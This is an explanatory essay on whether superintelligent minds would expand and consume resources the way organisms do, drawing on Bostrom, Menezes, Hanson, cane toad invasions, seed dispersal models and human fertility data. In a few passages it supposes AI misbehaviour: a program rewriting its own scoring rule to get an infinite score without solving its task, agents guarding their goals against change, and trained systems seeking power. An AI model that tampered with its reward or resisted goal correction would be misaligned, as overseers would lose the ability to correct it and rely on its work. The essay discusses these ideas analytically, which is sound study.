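# Whether superintelligent agents would spread and use resources as living things do

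## The question and the two ways expansion can come about

Living things tend to spread. Weeds come up in cracked paving, mussels coat the hulls of ships, and a plant or animal that reaches an island where it has no enemies can overrun it within a few generations. Biologists explain this by natural selection, in which heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common without anyone intending it. Lineages that moved into free space left more descendants than those that stayed put, so most living things today descend from the ones that moved.

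People who write about the far future often expect advanced minds, whether they are our descendants, our machines or somebody else's, to spread and use resources as living things do. They usually cite the saying that life fills every available niche (a niche is roughly a set of conditions and resources on which a species can live). If the saying holds for anything able to spread, these minds would go on to fill the planets and then the stars. Ćirković (2008) called the saying a cliché in *Against the Empire*, arguing that niche-filling is a consequence of natural selection and not part of life or intelligence as such.

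This disagreement matters to astronomy because it bears on the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that technological civilisations could have arisen long ago in many places, yet we see no sign of them. Ćirković cites an estimate that the median rocky planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, which would give other civilisations a long head start. But the absence of any sign is puzzling only if a civilisation with that head start would have spread far enough for us to notice.

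The question is whether the saying holds for minds that plan. Unlike a weed, such a mind can choose to leave free space alone, and it can also find reasons to take it.

### Selection and planning

Natural selection and planning both produce things that look made for a purpose, and English uses the same verbs for both, which causes much of the confusion between them.

Selection acts on populations. It needs variants that pass on their differences and leave different numbers of descendants. Genes meet these conditions, and other things might too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same logic to any systems that compete and vary. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that selection cannot "see" an individual organism in a specific situation and fit its behaviour to that situation (quoted in LessWrong Wiki, *Adaptation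 executors*). Selection also doesn't take future effects into account, so a variant that does well now but will ruin its habitat in ten generations still spreads until then.

To say that selection "favours" a trait therefore means only that its carriers left more descendants than the others did. Even a small difference has a large effect if it lasts. If two variants start in equal numbers and one leaves 1% more descendants per generation, after a thousand generations it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one (1.01^1000), without anything happening that an observer would call a contest.

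An agent optimises when it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about an outcome it prefers. It compares its own options before acting on any of them. A chess player, for example, can reject a losing move without playing it. An agent can also accept a loss this year for a gain in ten years, or abandon a profitable course if it foresees a result it doesn't want. The agent favours an outcome in the ordinary sense of the word, and that outcome may have nothing to do with descendants.

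The first process produced the only examples we have of the second. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) describes a blind optimisation process that eventually gave rise to minds with explicit models and deliberate goals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes some of the steps between, using the psychologist Donald T. Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that would otherwise have killed it. Taste is a proxy for fitness, and like any proxy it sometimes fails, since some poisonous fruit is sweet.

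Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which takes its title and main claim from Tooby and Cosmides, discusses how far such proxies can drift from what they once secured. A fitness-maximiser would be an agent that aimed to leave as many copies of its genes as possible. An adaptation-executer is a creature that runs whatever machinery worked for its ancestors. Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago that taste steered people towards the scarcest and most important food they could get. In rich countries calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but the taste hasn't changed. Yudkowsky writes that someone who deliberately set out to maximise their genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yet people do eat cookies, and they may even plan carefully to get chocolate, then put on weight,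 go on fewer dates and have fewer children, which is the reverse of the pattern that produced the taste.

This weakens the saying about niches even for living things. Organisms do things that used to lead to more organisms, and in new surroundings the same behaviour may lead to fewer. None of them is trying to fill a niche. The saying describes lineages fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence of what a particular creature wants, and weaker still for a mind without that evolutionary history.

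### A colony and a mine

A few bacteria on a warm dish of nutrient jelly will feed and divide. Some kinds also steer towards food. Heylighen describes how a swimming bacterium that senses food getting scarcer changes direction until it is heading towards more. Eventually a film of cells covers the dish, and growth stops because the food has run out or the cells' own waste has poisoned them.

Cells spread across a dish without deciding to, and they couldn't decide to leave part of it empty. If a mutant divided more slowly while there was still food, its descendants would make up a shrinking share of the colony, and other cells would take the space they left. Selection produced the cells' tendency to divide, and it would still remove any line of cells that lost it. This is expansion by selection, which happens because the variants that spread come to make up most of the population.

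A mining company with rights to a valley may sink one shaft after another until the workings run from end to end, and from the air the valley looks rather like the dish. But the company sank each shaft because its managers expected the ore to sell for more than the digging cost. This is expansion by choice, which happens because an agent judges that expanding serves its goals. The company stops when the next tonne would cost more to mine than it sells for, usually with ore still in the ground. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) makes the general point that agents without easy ways to acquire resources or turn them into something useful may often find that getting more is not worth the investment.

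The bacteria and the mining company respond differently when conditions change. If the price of ore halves, the company will leave a valley that is still full of it, whereas nothing comparable would make the bacteria leave a dish still full of food. If more food is added, the colony grows to match, but the company might ignore a second seam because its owners have made their money and want to retire. Predicting the size of the colony requires knowing about food, waste and the walls of the dish, while for the mine it is more useful to know what the owners want and what they believe about next year's price.

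Being able to plan does not by itself exempt an agent from selection. Real companies, for example, are subject to both processes at once. If a hundred mining firms compete, and those that reinvest all their profits outgrow those whose owners retire, then after some decades reinvesting firms will own most of the mines, even though people chose to dig every shaft. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the same point about values. People may decide that they do not care much about winning the evolutionary game, he argues, but then they must accept that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior".

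### Occupying, using and multiplying

A bacterium that settles on a patch of jelly holds the place, consumes what is there and turns it into more bacteria. Occupying space, using resources and multiplying go together so regularly in organisms that we use one word, "spread", for all three. A mining company can do some of these without the others. It can hold a licence over a valley for decades without digging, or dig out the whole valley without founding a second company.

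Population growth, spatial spread and resource use could be even less closely linked in postbiological minds, which no longer depend on evolved bodies and genetic inheritance. Ćirković imagines a civilisation that brings material home from neighbouring planetary systems without settling them, and allows that an intelligent species with a population of one could control its surroundings as thoroughly as any other. A mind that runs as software can copy itself exactly, so it could store a million copies on hardware it already had. Small observation probes could maintain a presence at every star in a galaxy while using almost no resources there.

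An argument about one of the three therefore doesn't settle the others. For example, showing that advanced minds would have no urge to reproduce doesn't show how much matter and energy they would want. A single mind with no offspring might still take apart an inhabited planet.

### What a very capable mind would want

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) uses Bostrom's standard definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every field that matters to them. This definition covers only the intellect's abilities, not its goals.

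A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which helps people pursue nearly anything else they care about, though nobody would say that humans have a drive to file. In his view, resources could likewise be worth gathering for almost any purpose a machine has, even if it has no drive to gather them.

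Bostrom also named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. An alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury, predators and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

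The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely, and Bostrom adds caveats even to that. A very simple mind might not have room for very complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies the thesis to trained systems, concluding that successfully training an AI to reason well about means does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power.

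This means we cannot infer that a superintelligence must want to spread just because every intelligent creature we know of descends from creatures that spread. Nor can we infer that a sufficiently wise mind would have outgrown the urge to acquire things. Bostrom lists renouncing material acquisitiveness among the values that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would share.

Menezes goes further. He argues that the wish to go on existing belongs to things that evolutionary processes produce, and that a mind designed without selection would end up doing nothing. He gives the example of a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle. Its score is 100 minus the number of moves if the tiles are in order, and zero minus the number of moves if they are not, so a two-move solution earns 98. If the program can rewrite its own scoring rule, it can set the score to infinity, which no solution can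 beat, and it then stops without solving the puzzle.

The weak point in Menezes's argument is which rule the program uses to score the option of rewriting its rule. A program that uses its present rule will rate that option poorly, because the tiles would still be out of order. Bostrom similarly argues that agents generally have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals unchanged, since a future self with different goals is less likely to achieve the present ones. Menezes's conclusion looks right for an agent that cares about the score itself, but it does not extend to every agent that did not evolve.

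Heylighen rejects orthogonality, at least for large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. He argues that because they learn from human writing, they absorb human values along with human knowledge. In his view, a mind that kept its values separate from its knowledge would be overwhelmed by possible courses of action, because it couldn't tell which ones were relevant. This might show that some combinations of mind and goal are impractical to build. Whether they are impossible is less clear, since an agent with one fixed goal could still use learned rules of thumb to search for means. Heylighen's view of expansion is close to Menezes's in any case. AI systems have not had to compete for resources to survive and reproduce, so he sees no reason to expect them to have the acquisitive drive that selection gave animals. That seems fair as a claim about final goals inherited from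 evolution, but an agent could still seek resources as a means to its goals without inheriting such a drive.

### Wanted, or merely favoured

A future can come about in two broad ways. Either a capable agent wants it and brings it about, or selective forces favour it without anyone trying to produce it. To predict the first kind of future, it makes sense to study the goals of the most powerful agents, but what competition rewards is a better guide to the second, because the agents' wishes will matter less and competition may change them over time.

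Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering. Farming communities therefore grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and people would probably have voted against farming if a vote had been possible. Assadi presents this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. If it is right, a forecast based on what the foragers wanted would have been wrong about the next several thousand years.

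Assadi finds three things that could let choice rather than competition shape the future. A world government might ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. Independent powers might coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. Assuming competition would prevail if none of these happened, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as none of them happening. Someone who gave each one even odds of failing to happen, given that the earlier ones had failed, would have to accept at least a one-in-eight chance of an evolutionary future.

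Choice prevails most completely in a singleton, a single decision-maker or fully coordinated group that can prevent rivals and deviations within its territory. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and even a universally enforced moral code as possible examples, and he allows that a singleton could contain many agents with their own goals. A singleton could also change which traits lead to more descendants, so that selection continued inside it on terms somebody had chosen. A world government with independent space colonies within reach would not qualify, so a singleton that expands must keep control of its colonies or cease to be one.

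People disagree about how much selection will matter in the long run. In *Why might the future be good?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks the common picture of the world falling towards a "Darwinian attractor" of cutthroat competition is essentially mistaken. His median expectation is a future much more altruistic than the present.

A simplified example shows the disagreement about expansion. Of a thousand colonies, 999 would rather stay where they are. Under a singleton that shares the majority's view, the remaining colony stays too. Without a singleton, and with free space in reach, that colony sends out ships. If its daughter colonies inherit the preference for sending ships, then after enough rounds most colonies descend from it, and anyone who predicted the outcome from what most of the original thousand wanted would have been wrong.

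## How organisms spread: cane toads, seeds and flour beetles

In 1935 people released cane toads in north-eastern Queensland to eat the insects damaging sugar cane. The toads failed to control the pests and have been spreading through tropical Australia ever since. Biologists have studied few invasions as closely, so this is a good case for checking what living things do when they have free space ahead of them.

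In the first decades, the toads advanced by 1 to 15 kilometres a year. By the time *Constructing an Invasion Machine* examined how the toads had changed as they spread, the front was advancing by 55 to 60 kilometres a year. Radio tracking shows that the front sped up because toads there move more than 200 metres on an average night, compared with less than 10 metres for toads in long-settled areas. A toad that moved 200 metres in the same direction every night would travel 73 kilometres in a year, so toads must follow fairly straight paths for the front to advance by nearly 60. Toads at the front do follow straighter paths than other toads.

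Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, found that longer-legged toads were over-represented at the invasion front. In later measurements, according to *It is lonely at the front*, leg length relative to body size fell as the toads crossed Australia and then rose again in the populations at the leading edge. Long legs help a toad leap away from a predator, but they may be poorly suited to months of slow travel over rough ground. Leg length therefore seems to be one part of the change, along with a toad's endurance, how straight a path it takes and how often it moves.

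Young toads bred and raised in captivity under the same conditions still differ according to where their parents came from, which is evidence that the toads evolved and were not just responding to new country. *The accelerating anuran* describes trials in which researchers used high-speed cameras to film toads hopping along a raceway. The differences between core and frontier toads also appeared in those raised in captivity.

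The fast toads arose on the Australian front. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* compares the Australian animals with toads in their native range, which are fairly sedentary. Toads that people took to Hawai'i stayed sedentary as well. These comparisons rule out the possibility that the frontier toads were the normal ones and that toads in the settled areas had slowed down.

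### Sorting by speed

Natural selection is one explanation for why an invasion front speeds up. The first toads to reach a pond find more food and fewer rivals, so they leave more offspring. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, accept that this often happens, but argue that another process, which they call spatial sorting, would speed up a front even if the fast animals had no more offspring than the slow ones.

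Suppose a generation of toads sets out from one pond, and the differences in how far they travel are partly inherited. A year later, the toads farthest out are the ones that moved fastest, kept going longest or turned back least. The slower toads are behind them, so toads at the edge can breed only with others that got that far. Some of their young inherit speed from one parent and stamina from the other, and travel farther than either parent. These young form the next edge, and the process repeats. It combines in single animals genes that were scattered through the original population, so it doesn't need new mutations.

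Shine and his co-authors compare this to a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. If the race stops now and then so that neighbouring boats can swap rowers, the leading boats will swap good rowers with each other, and the best of the new crews will be better than any at the start.

To check that sorting could work alone, researchers built a simulation in which the genes for movement did not affect how many offspring an animal left. After 500 generations in a fixed space, the population showed no trend towards moving more or less. After 100 generations of expansion into empty space, genes for high mobility had become common at the front.

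Sorting makes fast variants more common at the expanding edge, as natural selection would, without any plan. Biologists don't normally count it as natural selection, because the fast variants need not leave more descendants overall. The same sorting could happen at an interstellar frontier, which is the basis of Robin Hanson's model of a colonisation race.

The traits that make toads at the front fast also cause spinal injuries, and the most mobile toads die at a higher rate. If frontier toads left fewer offspring than slower ones, natural selection could not explain their speed, and sorting would be the only likely cause left. The injuries and deaths suggest that they do leave fewer, but Shine and colleagues say that nobody has the data to compare how many offspring fast and slow toads leave over a lifetime. The simulation shows that sorting can produce fast toads, and the acceleration in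 Australia is real, but how much of it sorting caused is still unknown.

Other species show the same pattern as cane toads. At the expanding edges of their ranges, lodgepole pines have seeds with larger wings relative to their weight, a larger share of crickets have long wings, and more of the female ants in a colony disperse. Someone who studied any of these species only at the edge would overestimate how much the species as a whole tends to move.

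### Why seeds leave a full habitat

A moving front needs empty space ahead of it, but the tendency to disperse can persist once the space is full. Hamilton and May (1977) showed this in *Dispersal in stable habitats*, even though a seed that stays is on ground where its parent did well and a seed that leaves will probably die.

The simplest version of their model has a very large number of sites, each holding one plant. Every plant produces a great many seeds and then dies. A fraction v of the seeds leave and the rest stay. Each seed that leaves survives the journey with probability p, and the survivors land on sites at random. At each site, one seed then grows into the next plant, and every seed there has an equal chance of being the one. No site is ever empty, all sites are equally good, and conditions don't change from year to year.

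Suppose every plant drops all its seeds at its own site, so each leaves exactly one successor. Now a mutant appears that sends half its seeds away, and one in ten of those survive. Its offspring still take its own site, since no other plant's seeds arrive there, and on average they take another 0.05 of a site elsewhere. The mutant leaves 1.05 successors while each of the others leaves 1, so its descendants take over.

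As they do, home sites stop being safe, because strangers' seeds begin to land on them. This sets a limit on how many seeds it pays to send. Consider one more seed from a given plant, which can stay or go:

- If it stays and wins, the family gains only if the seed beat a stranger. If it beat a sibling, the family would have held the site anyway. Out of every seed's worth of production, 1 − v stays at home and pv arrives from outside, so the share of strangers on a site is pv / (1 − v + pv).
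- If it goes, it survives with probability p, and then nearly every seed it competes with is a stranger.

Each seed on a site has the same chance in the lottery, so staying and going are equally good when

pv / (1 − v + pv) = p.

Dividing both sides by p and rearranging gives v = 1 − v + pv, and so

v = 1 / (2 − p).

If less than this fraction of seeds is leaving, few seeds from other plants land near each parent, and a plant does better by sending more of its own away. If more are leaving, it does better by keeping more. The fraction is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning no mutant with a different fraction can invade a population that has it.

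If a departing seed has a one in ten chance of surviving the journey (p = 0.1), the fraction that leaves is 1/1.9, or about 53%. Out of a thousand seeds, about 526 leave, of which around 53 arrive somewhere alive and the other 473 die. A more dangerous journey changes this fraction surprisingly little. Even if only one traveller in a thousand survived, slightly more than half would still leave. They leave because a departing seed, even if it dies, reduces the competition its relatives face at home. *The evolution of dispersal in spatially varying environments* (2001) lists competition between relatives as one of three main explanations for why organisms disperse despite the danger.

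A planner who ran the whole meadow and wanted as many plants as possible would keep the seeds at home. Every site holds one plant whether or not seeds travel, so the 473 deaths per plant don't increase the number of plants. If possible, the planner would also put the material that now goes into wings and fluff to some other use. In a real meadow, where fires and disease clear sites, the planner would want some seeds to travel, but only enough to refill the gaps. The 53% comes from plants competing with each other for sites that are already full, and it doesn't increase the space the species occupies or the number of plants in it.

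The result also depends on sites being small enough that a seed competes mostly with its siblings. Kisdi (2016) analysed a version in which some individuals live in small patches and others do not. The evolutionarily stable outcome in that version is a mixture of two types. One disperses a fraction of its offspring between one half and the Hamilton–May fraction, and the other never disperses.

### Flour beetles and the hope of restraint

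Selection among individuals can waste half the seeds in a meadow, and some biologists hoped that selection among groups would be less wasteful. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food supply. According to *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997), the argument is that groups differ in how often they die out, and those whose members limit themselves die out less often, so self-limiting behaviour spreads even though it puts the individuals who practise it at a disadvantage.

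Some observations seemed to fit, since animals often produce far fewer young than they could. Lecture notes from the University of Utah mention a flicker, a kind of woodpecker, that laid 71 eggs, many times the usual clutch. But a bird can have selfish reasons to lay few eggs. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on the controversy, Yudkowsky points out that a parent may raise more surviving young from four large eggs than from eight small ones. Such a bird lays the number that works best for itself, rather than holding back to leave food for its neighbours.

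George C. Williams and others raised a more basic problem. In a group of restrained breeders, a mutant that breeds freely gets the food the others leave and has more young. Its descendants spread through the group long before the group starves. Restraint can survive only if its benefits go mostly to other restrainers. Yudkowsky gives the condition as C/B < F_ST, where C is the loss to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are compared with the population at large.

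Restraint can persist, but the conditions it needs are hard to satisfy. Yudkowsky describes a simulation with assumptions quite favorable to restraint: it costs an animal 3% of its fitness, groups made up wholly of restrained animals do twice as well as selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Restrained and selfish animals coexist under these conditions, but the restrained ones disappear if the group size rises to 50 or the fitness cost to 6%.

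The right conditions for group selection might be rare in nature, but they can be created in a laboratory. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept many separate populations of the red flour beetle and imposed selection among them every 37 days. In one treatment he selected for populations with many adults, and in another for populations with few. He also kept control populations to see what selection among individuals did without selection among groups.

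The populations responded, but restraint doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Cannibalism was among the traits that had changed. Adult flour beetles eat eggs, and a population that eats more of them will have fewer adults a month later. Yudkowsky writes as though cannibalism were the whole result. Wade's own summary doesn't go that far, but cannibalism's part in the result is enough to support Yudkowsky's lesson. Biologists who found restraint beautiful had looked for a way selection could produce it. Yudkowsky argues that if they had asked only what would make groups small, they would have thought of animals eating each other's young long before animals choosing to have fewer.

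The average in Wade's controls fell from over 200 adults to near 50, although nobody was selecting for small populations. If selection among individuals was responsible, as the controls were meant to test, then the beetles that competed best against their neighbours brought the population down to about a quarter of its original size. Hamilton and May's plants still fill every site despite wasting seeds, whereas the beetle population shrank on the same regular supply of flour.

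Flour beetles don't reliably hold back when food is short, either. In the experiments reported in *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment*, populations of the species Wade studied appeared to collapse after the sixth month as food ran low. A related species in the same conditions had not collapsed when the experiment ended after seven months.

Laboratory evidence partly supports the defenders of group selection. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists a dozen laboratory studies in beetles, cress, rats, hens and microbes, all of which found a significant response to selection among groups. The responses were larger than expected from the classical models, and Goodnight gives two main reasons. In the models, members of successful groups mixed before forming new ones, whereas Wade let each successful group found its own daughter groups, so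 differences between groups could build up. The models also treated each gene's effect as separate, but the size of a beetle population depends in large part on how the beetles affect each other.

This makes group selection a stronger force than Yudkowsky's simulation suggests, at least where someone runs it deliberately. It doesn't vindicate Wynne-Edwards's use of group selection to explain how populations regulate their own size, which Goodnight himself counts among the "dismal failures" of the approach. In the laboratory, unlike in the wild, a person with a goal decides which groups breed.

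Even when people do the selecting, the result can be the opposite of what they intended. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) describes an experiment in which selecting individual beetles for a high rate of emigration produced lines that emigrated less. In another of Goodnight's experiments, researchers selected for emigration in containers that held two beetle species together. The selected lines differed as intended, but the difference vanished when each species lived alone. It returned when the beetles lived with an unselected strain of the other species, so how much a beetle spreads can depend on whether another species is present.

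### Does life fill every niche?

We can test the saying that life fills every available niche by looking for places where a given species could live but doesn't. The saying is hard to test if a niche means whatever some species lives on, because then no niche can be empty.

Tropical Australia had the warmth, water and insects that cane toads need long before people introduced them in 1935, but the toads could not cross the sea on their own. Every successful introduction of a foreign species likewise shows that the species had not reached everywhere it could live. This doesn't mean that food was going to waste, because one could fairly argue that other animals were already eating the insects in Australia and the toads took over resources that were in use.

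The history of life on land is better evidence that niches can be truly vacant. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, and the oldest known forests are a little under 400 million years old. For nearly nine-tenths of life's history, there was light, air and bare ground but no trees to use them. Selection can only spread variants that exist, so a way of living that needs many new parts may take a very long time to evolve. An engineer who wanted trees would not have needed each part to be useful as soon as it was added.

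The spread of a species also has limits. A toad front will eventually meet country that is too dry or too cold, and selection often fails to adapt the animals to these conditions and push the edge outward. One reason, which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane raised in the 1950s, is that migrants from the crowded centre keep joining the sparse population at the margin. They bring genes that suit the centre, which can swamp any early adaptation to the margin.

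Many island birds and insects cannot fly, although their ancestors flew there. The usual explanation, which goes back to Darwin, is that island animals that fly off tend to be lost at sea. Shine and colleagues offer a simpler one. If the strong fliers leave, only weak fliers remain to breed on the island, and after enough generations none of the animals there can fly. This would happen even if those that left reached the mainland and thrived. The departures that bring strong dispersers to a frontier can therefore also remove them from the population left behind. Łomnicki (2006), in *Population regulation by dispersal under selection pressure for and against dispersal*, tested a related hypothesis in another flour beetle, that selection within a single local population acts against dispersal.

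The saying holds only for lineages, and only under certain conditions. Where empty, suitable space is within reach and the tendency to move is heritable, the animals at the edge will eventually be those that move most, and they will usually keep going until something stops them. Even in a full habitat, competition between relatives can keep a large share of offspring travelling. Neither process guarantees that a species will reach every place it could live or make the fullest use of the places it has. We also can't infer from either process what an animal would do if it could choose, as people now do when they decide to have small families.

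Even for a single species, predicting how far animals will move requires knowing where they are. Cane toads barely move in their native range or in Hawai'i, but in northern Australia they travel so much that they damage their spines. The species alone would not have been enough to predict this difference, but knowing that toads had not yet colonised the land to the west would have helped a good deal.

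## Humans: smaller families and growing resource use

Humans are the only species that we know of that can foresee where its evolved tendencies will lead and act against them, so human history is the obvious place to look for whether planning changes how living things spread. Over the past two centuries, families have become much smaller, while humanity's total energy use has kept growing.

### The demographic transition

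The demographic transition is the shift from short lives and large families to long lives and small ones. Death rates fall first, especially among children, while parents go on having as many children as before, so the population grows quickly. Later, birth rates fall too, so growth slows and the population eventually levels off or shrinks. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes this transition as a universal feature of social and economic development, with countries differing mainly in how far along they are.

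According to that edition, which the UN Population Division still lists as its flagship report in 2026, women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy and South Korea, are below 1.4. The UN expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier. Most of the growth until the 2050s will happen because today's population is young, so the number of women of childbearing age will keep rising for decades even as each has fewer children.

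The world's population may peak sooner than the UN projects. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who argue that the UN has not caught up with recent falls in fertility in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. They estimate world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 births per woman. They put the worldwide replacement level at about 2.20, a little above the usual 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that the gap between the two figures is well within measurement error. Their projected peak of about nine billion people around 2056 differs from the UN's by a much wider margin. Very low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries, with Thailand at 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia at 1.01.

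Humans mostly inherited a liking for sex and an attachment to children, and contraception lets them have sex without having children. Smaller families are therefore not simply a result of people overruling an evolved urge to reproduce. Birth rates also don't measure exactly what people want. The UN notes that couples in fast-growing populations often have more children than they wish, while people in shrinking ones often have fewer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that modern societies have made large families more expensive and childlessness less of a disadvantage. On any of these accounts, people are responding to circumstances and preferences that have little to do with how many descendants they will leave, and nobody chose the worldwide total that results.

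### Energy use keeps rising

World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). It passed 600 exajoules for the first time, and Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* adds that every source of energy, from coal to solar, reached a record. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules.)

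Divided among 8.2 billion people, 600 exajoules a year is about 73 billion joules each, or a continuous 2.3 kilowatts. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts from food, so the average person uses more than twenty times as much energy as their body does, counting the heat that power stations and engines waste.

Population growth explains only part of the increase. Judge et al. (2024) put population growth at around 80 million people a year, or about 1% of the total, so energy use per person rose by roughly 0.7% in 2025. The rise per person is clearer over a longer period. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* says that energy use has grown sixfold since the first edition of the Energy Institute's yearly review, which is now in its 75th. World population has roughly tripled in that time, so use per person has about doubled. The world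 economy grew fourteenfold, which means that total energy use rose even though people got much more out of each joule.

Use of raw materials such as sand, metal ore and timber has also grown faster than population over the past half-century. Judge et al. note that consumption rises with economic development and is far higher in rich countries. Many people's consumption could therefore grow a great deal before it matched what the rich consume now. Asia Pacific has been the main source of growth in fossil fuel consumption over the past decade, yet its consumption per person remains below the world average, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy*.

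The United States and Britain are exceptions. Both use less energy per person than they did fifty years ago, though they now import many goods that they used to make. People's demand for energy may level off at some degree of comfort, but world energy use per person is nowhere near levelling off. If it kept growing at 0.7% a year, total use would go on rising after the population peak, because the UN projects a population decline of only about 1% between the mid-2080s and 2100.

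Waste heat from human energy use kept increasing throughout the period in which families were getting smaller. Falling birth rates look like good evidence that intelligent beings outgrow expansion, but only if expansion means growth in numbers rather than in resource use.

Falling birth rates are an equal problem for the claim that life always expands. People began having fewer children while food was becoming more plentiful, and some of the lowest birth rates are in countries where hardly anyone goes hungry. A biologist who predicted human numbers from the food supply, as one could for bacteria on a dish, would have been badly wrong. The biologist could still reply that seven or eight generations is a short time and that natural selection hasn't finished acting.

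### The case that selection will return

Collins and Page (2018) make this reply with numbers in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Relatives tend to have similar numbers of children, and twin studies suggest that some of this similarity is genetic. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation in a population that genetic differences account for. In countries that have been through the demographic transition, most estimates of the heritability of the number of children fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

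Before the transition, the heritability of family size seems to have been close to zero. This is expected, since selection removes variants that lower the number of offspring until little variation is left. Then contraception, new kinds of work and new ideas about family life arrived, and people with different genes responded differently. A stronger wish for children may have made little difference when nearly every couple had many, but it could matter a great deal once couples could choose. The ability to plan families may therefore have created heritable differences in family size that selection could act on.

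Collins and Page's model rests on the fact that children from large families outnumber children from small ones. If half of all women have no children and half have four, the average woman has two, but every child grows up in a family of four. More generally, let f be the average number of children per woman and θ the average family size as the children would report it. The change in fertility over one generation is then

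Δf = h²(θ − f),

where h² is the heritability. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. For that distribution θ is always f + 1, so the formula reduces to Δf = h². With their heritability of 0.3, fertility goes up by 0.3 children per generation. A generation in the model lasts 30 years, so a country that has completed the transition gains roughly 0.85 of a child between 2015 and 2100.

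This replaced the UN's assumption at the time that fertility in such countries would hover around a long-term average. The change raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21, and projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. The projected chance that population would stabilise this century was under 5%.

One weakness of the formula is that the increase of 0.3 is the same whether women have one child on average or five, so nothing in the model ever stops it. Collins and Page acknowledge that the model also leaves out any further cultural change that lowers birth rates, and that new ways of living could delay the recovery. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson points out that the projection assumes the present decline soon stops near replacement. One of the paper's authors replied there that heritability works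 against the decline, but that it is fair to question whether it will bring fertility back above replacement.

So far culture has been the stronger force. Bet On It's *American Fertility Still Runs in Families* finds that in American data from 2000 to 2022, people with more siblings had more children, but four years of the general downward trend more than cancelled the effect of one extra sibling. The upward pressure may well be real, but the downward trend could still outweigh it for a long time.

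### Children who leave

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, argue that even if parents with many children tend to have children who do the same, the population need not eventually grow, because enough of the children born into a group with large families also have to stay in it.

A hypothetical population has 1,000 women. The example counts only daughters, so replacement is one daughter per woman. In the majority, 980 women have an average of 0.8 daughters each, and all of their daughters stay in the majority. The other 20 women belong to a minority whose women have an average of two daughters each, or about four children. Some of those daughters join the majority and have small families.

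If 20% leave, each minority woman has on average 1.6 daughters who stay (2 × 0.8), and the minority grows by 60% per generation. If 60% leave, the average is 0.8, and the minority shrinks. The two populations develop as follows.

| Generation | Total, 20% leave | Of whom minority | Total, 60% leave | Of whom minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 698 | 51 | 678 | 13 |
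| 4 | 594 | 131 | 459 | 8 |
| 6 | 758 | 336 | 309 | 5 |
| 8 | 1,451 | 859 | 208 | 3 |
| 10 | 3,403 | 2,199 | 140 | 2 |

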